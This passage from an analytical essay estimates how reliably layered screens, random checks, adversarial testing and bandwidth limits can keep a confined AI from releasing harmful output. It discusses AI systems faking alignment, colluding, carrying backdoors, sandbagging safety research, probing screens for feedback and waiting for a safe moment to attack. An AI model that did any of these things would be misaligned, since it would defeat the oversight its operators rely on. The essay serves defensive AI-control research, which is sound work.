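Besides screens, layers can include techniques for training a safe AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, examines whether different techniques would fail together. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail at once only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincided.

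Dung and Mai compare seven techniques. Three fit easily into how developers already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from an AI that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgments of a weaker supervisor.

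The other four are less established. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and alters them. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs and then trains a stronger one on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.

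| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model starts pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
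| Several AIs collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave widely | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| The lessons of alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

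RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, the easiest techniques to adopt, share almost all their failure conditions, so using all three may add little more protection than using one. Dung and Mai also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks could all fail to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger.

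Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on measurement. Some entries in their table are debatable. For example, they mark iterated amplification as free of both deception and collusion, although they accept in the text that it may be prone to both. Still, they sensibly advise that a technique that fails under unusual conditions may be more useful as an extra layer than a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

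Some of the conditions that might defeat debate and representation engineering could easily occur together, because the same AI could bring them about. A model that pretended to be aligned might defeat representation engineering, and if it also colluded with its opponent, it might defeat debate. The table misses this because it treats each condition separately. The two methods look like a good pair there because they share only one listed failure condition, the dangerous carry-over from training.

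### The dispute over terrorism risk

Security analysts have argued for years about whether methods from reactor safety work against people who choose their targets. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US national laboratories proposed that the new Department of Homeland Security use probabilistic risk assessment. One common version was

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}$$

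where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds and consequence is the harm it does.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between the three terms and that attackers adapt to defences. Cox preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence. If the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, the defender looks for

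$$\min_d \max_a L(d,a)$$

where $L$ is the loss from attack $a$ against defence $d$. The maximum plays the same role here as in the worst-case miss rate. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, also distinguished terrorists from natural hazards because terrorists can observe a defender's weaknesses.

Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach in 2010, arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst knows and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from storms or machine failures in this respect. Brown and Cox replied with a series of invented examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011).

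In one example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can reduce the death toll of one attack to 100,000, or of both to 200,000. An ordinary analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender spends the whole budget on defending against B.

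But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40 percent chance that it won't, and the attacker will then try A. Defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the budget between A and B saves 576,000. If the attacker's research could change the odds only slightly, defending only against B would still be best. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, even though both sides start with the same probabilities.

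Another example shows how a success rate can mislead when it combines two kinds of attacker:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works better than attack A for both groups, but A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who has only the totals will therefore conclude that A is the greater danger. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and everyone switches to B, each group will succeed about twice as often. Likewise, a screen's miss rate on a test collection may mostly reflect who wrote the test outputs.

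Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who ranks five attacks by likelihood and an attacker who knows the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, and so chooses the third.

Ezell and Collins answered in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternative methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. They were right about the counterexample, but refuting a claim about one method doesn't show that another works at scale.

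The letter also mentioned a US military programme for predicting political crises, which aimed for 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation that found simple models could nearly reach that target by relying on the recent past. Such a model is right as long as nothing changes, but misses every new conflict. A screen can similarly score well on average if most of its test outputs resemble ones that people have caught before.

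In *Modeling Adversary Decisions in Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, Reinhardt and Jha argue that the failures come from poor practice, not from probabilistic analysis itself. They say an analyst can assign probabilities to an adversary's aims, knowledge, abilities and way of making decisions, and update them as evidence arrives. Jha (2026) makes the same argument about hackers in *Modeling Cyber Adversaries*.

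This approach does produce a number for the three screens. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the sender can predict all of them and has an output that passes. If it can't, suppose that it is limited to one blind try. The chance of a release is then

$$P = \pi + (1 - \pi) \times 10^{-6}$$

If $\pi$ is 1 in 1,000, $P$ is also about 1 in 1,000, and the miss rates hardly affect the result. Reinhardt and Jha are probably right that the mathematics can handle an adversary. But nearly all the risk then comes from $\pi$, a judgment about the sender that can't come from testing the screens on a fixed collection.

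Government agencies still use probabilistic methods alongside others. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes the NRC as expanding its probabilistic analysis to include adversaries' intentions and capabilities. The Department of Homeland Security chooses among several methods, depending on the request.

### A specified threat

For sabotage, US nuclear regulation starts from a description of the attackers rather than an estimate of how often they will come. The public version of this description, called the design basis threat, is in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, in the online edition of the federal code, which gives no probability for any of the threats it lists. Plants must prepare for well-trained attackers who are willing to die and know which equipment to destroy. The attackers may have automatic weapons, explosives and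 help from an insider, and may enter at several points at once. The rule also covers cyberattacks and vehicle bombs on land and water.

The NRC says plants must be able to defend against such attackers "with high assurance". The threat has been in the rules since 1979, and the agency reviews it regularly. In July 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting eight parts of its regulations, but POWER magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* does not list the part on physical security among them.

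Once analysts have specified an attack, they can still estimate the probability that each barrier will detect the attackers and how long it will delay them. These estimates apply only to the attack described, so analysts don't have to guess how often it will happen. The estimates may be far too optimistic if the real attackers are stronger than those described.

Ee and colleagues recommend a similar catalogue for AI, listing attackers' methods based on real incidents and on research into what is possible. They would extend existing catalogues of attacks on AI systems to cover attacks that use AI. Their proposal is mainly about human attackers, so to specify the threat from a confined AI, operators would have to describe the AI itself. They might assume, for example, that it knows how every screen works and has practised on copies, but can make only 100 attempts and can't predict the operators'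 random numbers. Operators would have to revise the description for each new model, since a more capable one might exceed it.

### Few attempts and little feedback

A limit on the number of attempts can restore a numerical bound if the sender can't predict the screens. Let $q$ be the highest probability, given everything the sender knows, that any one harmful output passes them all. If the sender learns only that each attempt has failed, its chance of success within $n$ attempts is at most

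$$n\,q$$

With $q$ at one in a million and ten attempts, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

The sender may do better if it can first test the screens with harmless outputs and see which pass. Each yes-or-no verdict can at most double its best chance of getting past the screens, by a limit that Issa and colleagues proved for leaked secrets. Ten verdicts could raise a chance of one in a million to about 1 in 1,000, and twenty could in principle raise it to certainty. A real sender would probably learn much less from each verdict, but operators who want a guarantee have to count every verdict, including any the sender got by practising on a copy of the screens.

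Operators could also shut the AI down permanently the first time they catch it. A blind sender then gets no second try. However, they have to recognise what they have caught. A screen can easily hold far more harmless outputs than harmful ones, so operators can't shut the AI down at every alarm. If they recognise a blocked harmful output with probability $r$, and the sender keeps trying blindly, the chance that one gets through before the shutdown is

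$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,r}$$

or roughly $q/r$. With $q$ at one in a million and $r$ at 1 percent, this is 1 in 10,000. The shutdown must also cover every copy of the AI. Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts ends the task, but ending one task doesn't stop the same model from trying again in another.

The threat of a shutdown also gives a strategic sender a reason to wait. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who attacks only when the chance of success is at least $p$. A patient attacker sets $p$ close to 1, so its attacks are rare but usually succeed. The formula above doesn't apply to this kind of sender. An AI that never saw a good opportunity might never attack, which would be a benefit, but operators couldn't conclude from a long quiet period that the screens were strong.

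### Checks the sender can't foresee

The difficulty with $q$ is that it depends on what the sender knows. Operators can partly control it by choosing their checks at random after the AI has committed itself to an output. If every harmful output would fail at least a share $c$ of the possible checks, then $k$ independently drawn checks all miss it with probability at most

$$(1-c)^k$$

For example, suppose a harmful program misbehaves on at least 1 percent of possible inputs and the tests can detect this. Three hundred random tests then miss it at most about 5 percent of the time, and 1,000 miss it at most about once in 23,000 times. This holds even if the AI knows how the operators draw the tests. Multiplying probabilities is correct here because the operators' random numbers make the draws independent.

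The bound disappears if some harmful output passes almost all of the checks, as a program would if it misbehaved only on one particular date. Choosing human reviewers at random also doesn't help against a text that would persuade all of them.

A check can instead be secret but fixed, like a password. The bound then depends on how hard the secret is to guess and how much the verdicts have already revealed about it. A screen built from the same model as the sender may be a poor secret, because the sender can use its own judgements to predict what the screen would notice. Operators can replace the secret regularly, but they need a genuinely different check each time.

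### Testing by adversaries

Testers can also search for outputs that pass, as an attacker would. Their results are more relevant than an average over a fixed collection, provided they count attempts correctly. Counting whole campaigns, each by a tester who starts afresh, is safer than counting single outputs, because 10,000 failed variations of one idea are not 10,000 independent pieces of evidence about a sender with a better idea.

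If 300 independent campaigns all fail, operators can be 95 percent confident that such a campaign succeeds less than about 1 percent of the time. After ten failed campaigns, they can rule out only success rates above about 26 percent. These figures apply to a confined AI only if the testers are at least as capable as the AI, know as much about the screens and have as many attempts, and if their campaigns are representative of what the AI might try.

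For the most capable models, the best available tester may be another copy of the same model. The copy might do the work badly on purpose, as OpenAI found one of its models did with some safety research. The operators would still learn from any gap it found, but its failure to find one would be convincing only if they had good reason to think it was trying.

### Barriers that ignore content

A connection limited to one megabit per second enforces that limit whatever the message contains, so the limit works as well in the worst case as on average. If the limiting device fails only for physical reasons, such as a broken part, engineers can estimate its failure rate and combine it with that of a second device, allowing for causes that could make both fail.

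This works only if the output cannot affect the device. Software that reads each packet before counting it might have a flaw that a specially written packet could exploit. The limit must also cover every route out, including any permitted server that forwards data.

Even then, the bound applies to the number of bits leaked, and it limits harm only under the conditions that Schroeder de Witt sets out. A limit on transfer speed can give operators time to stop the theft of a model's weights, but it does little to protect a short encryption key.
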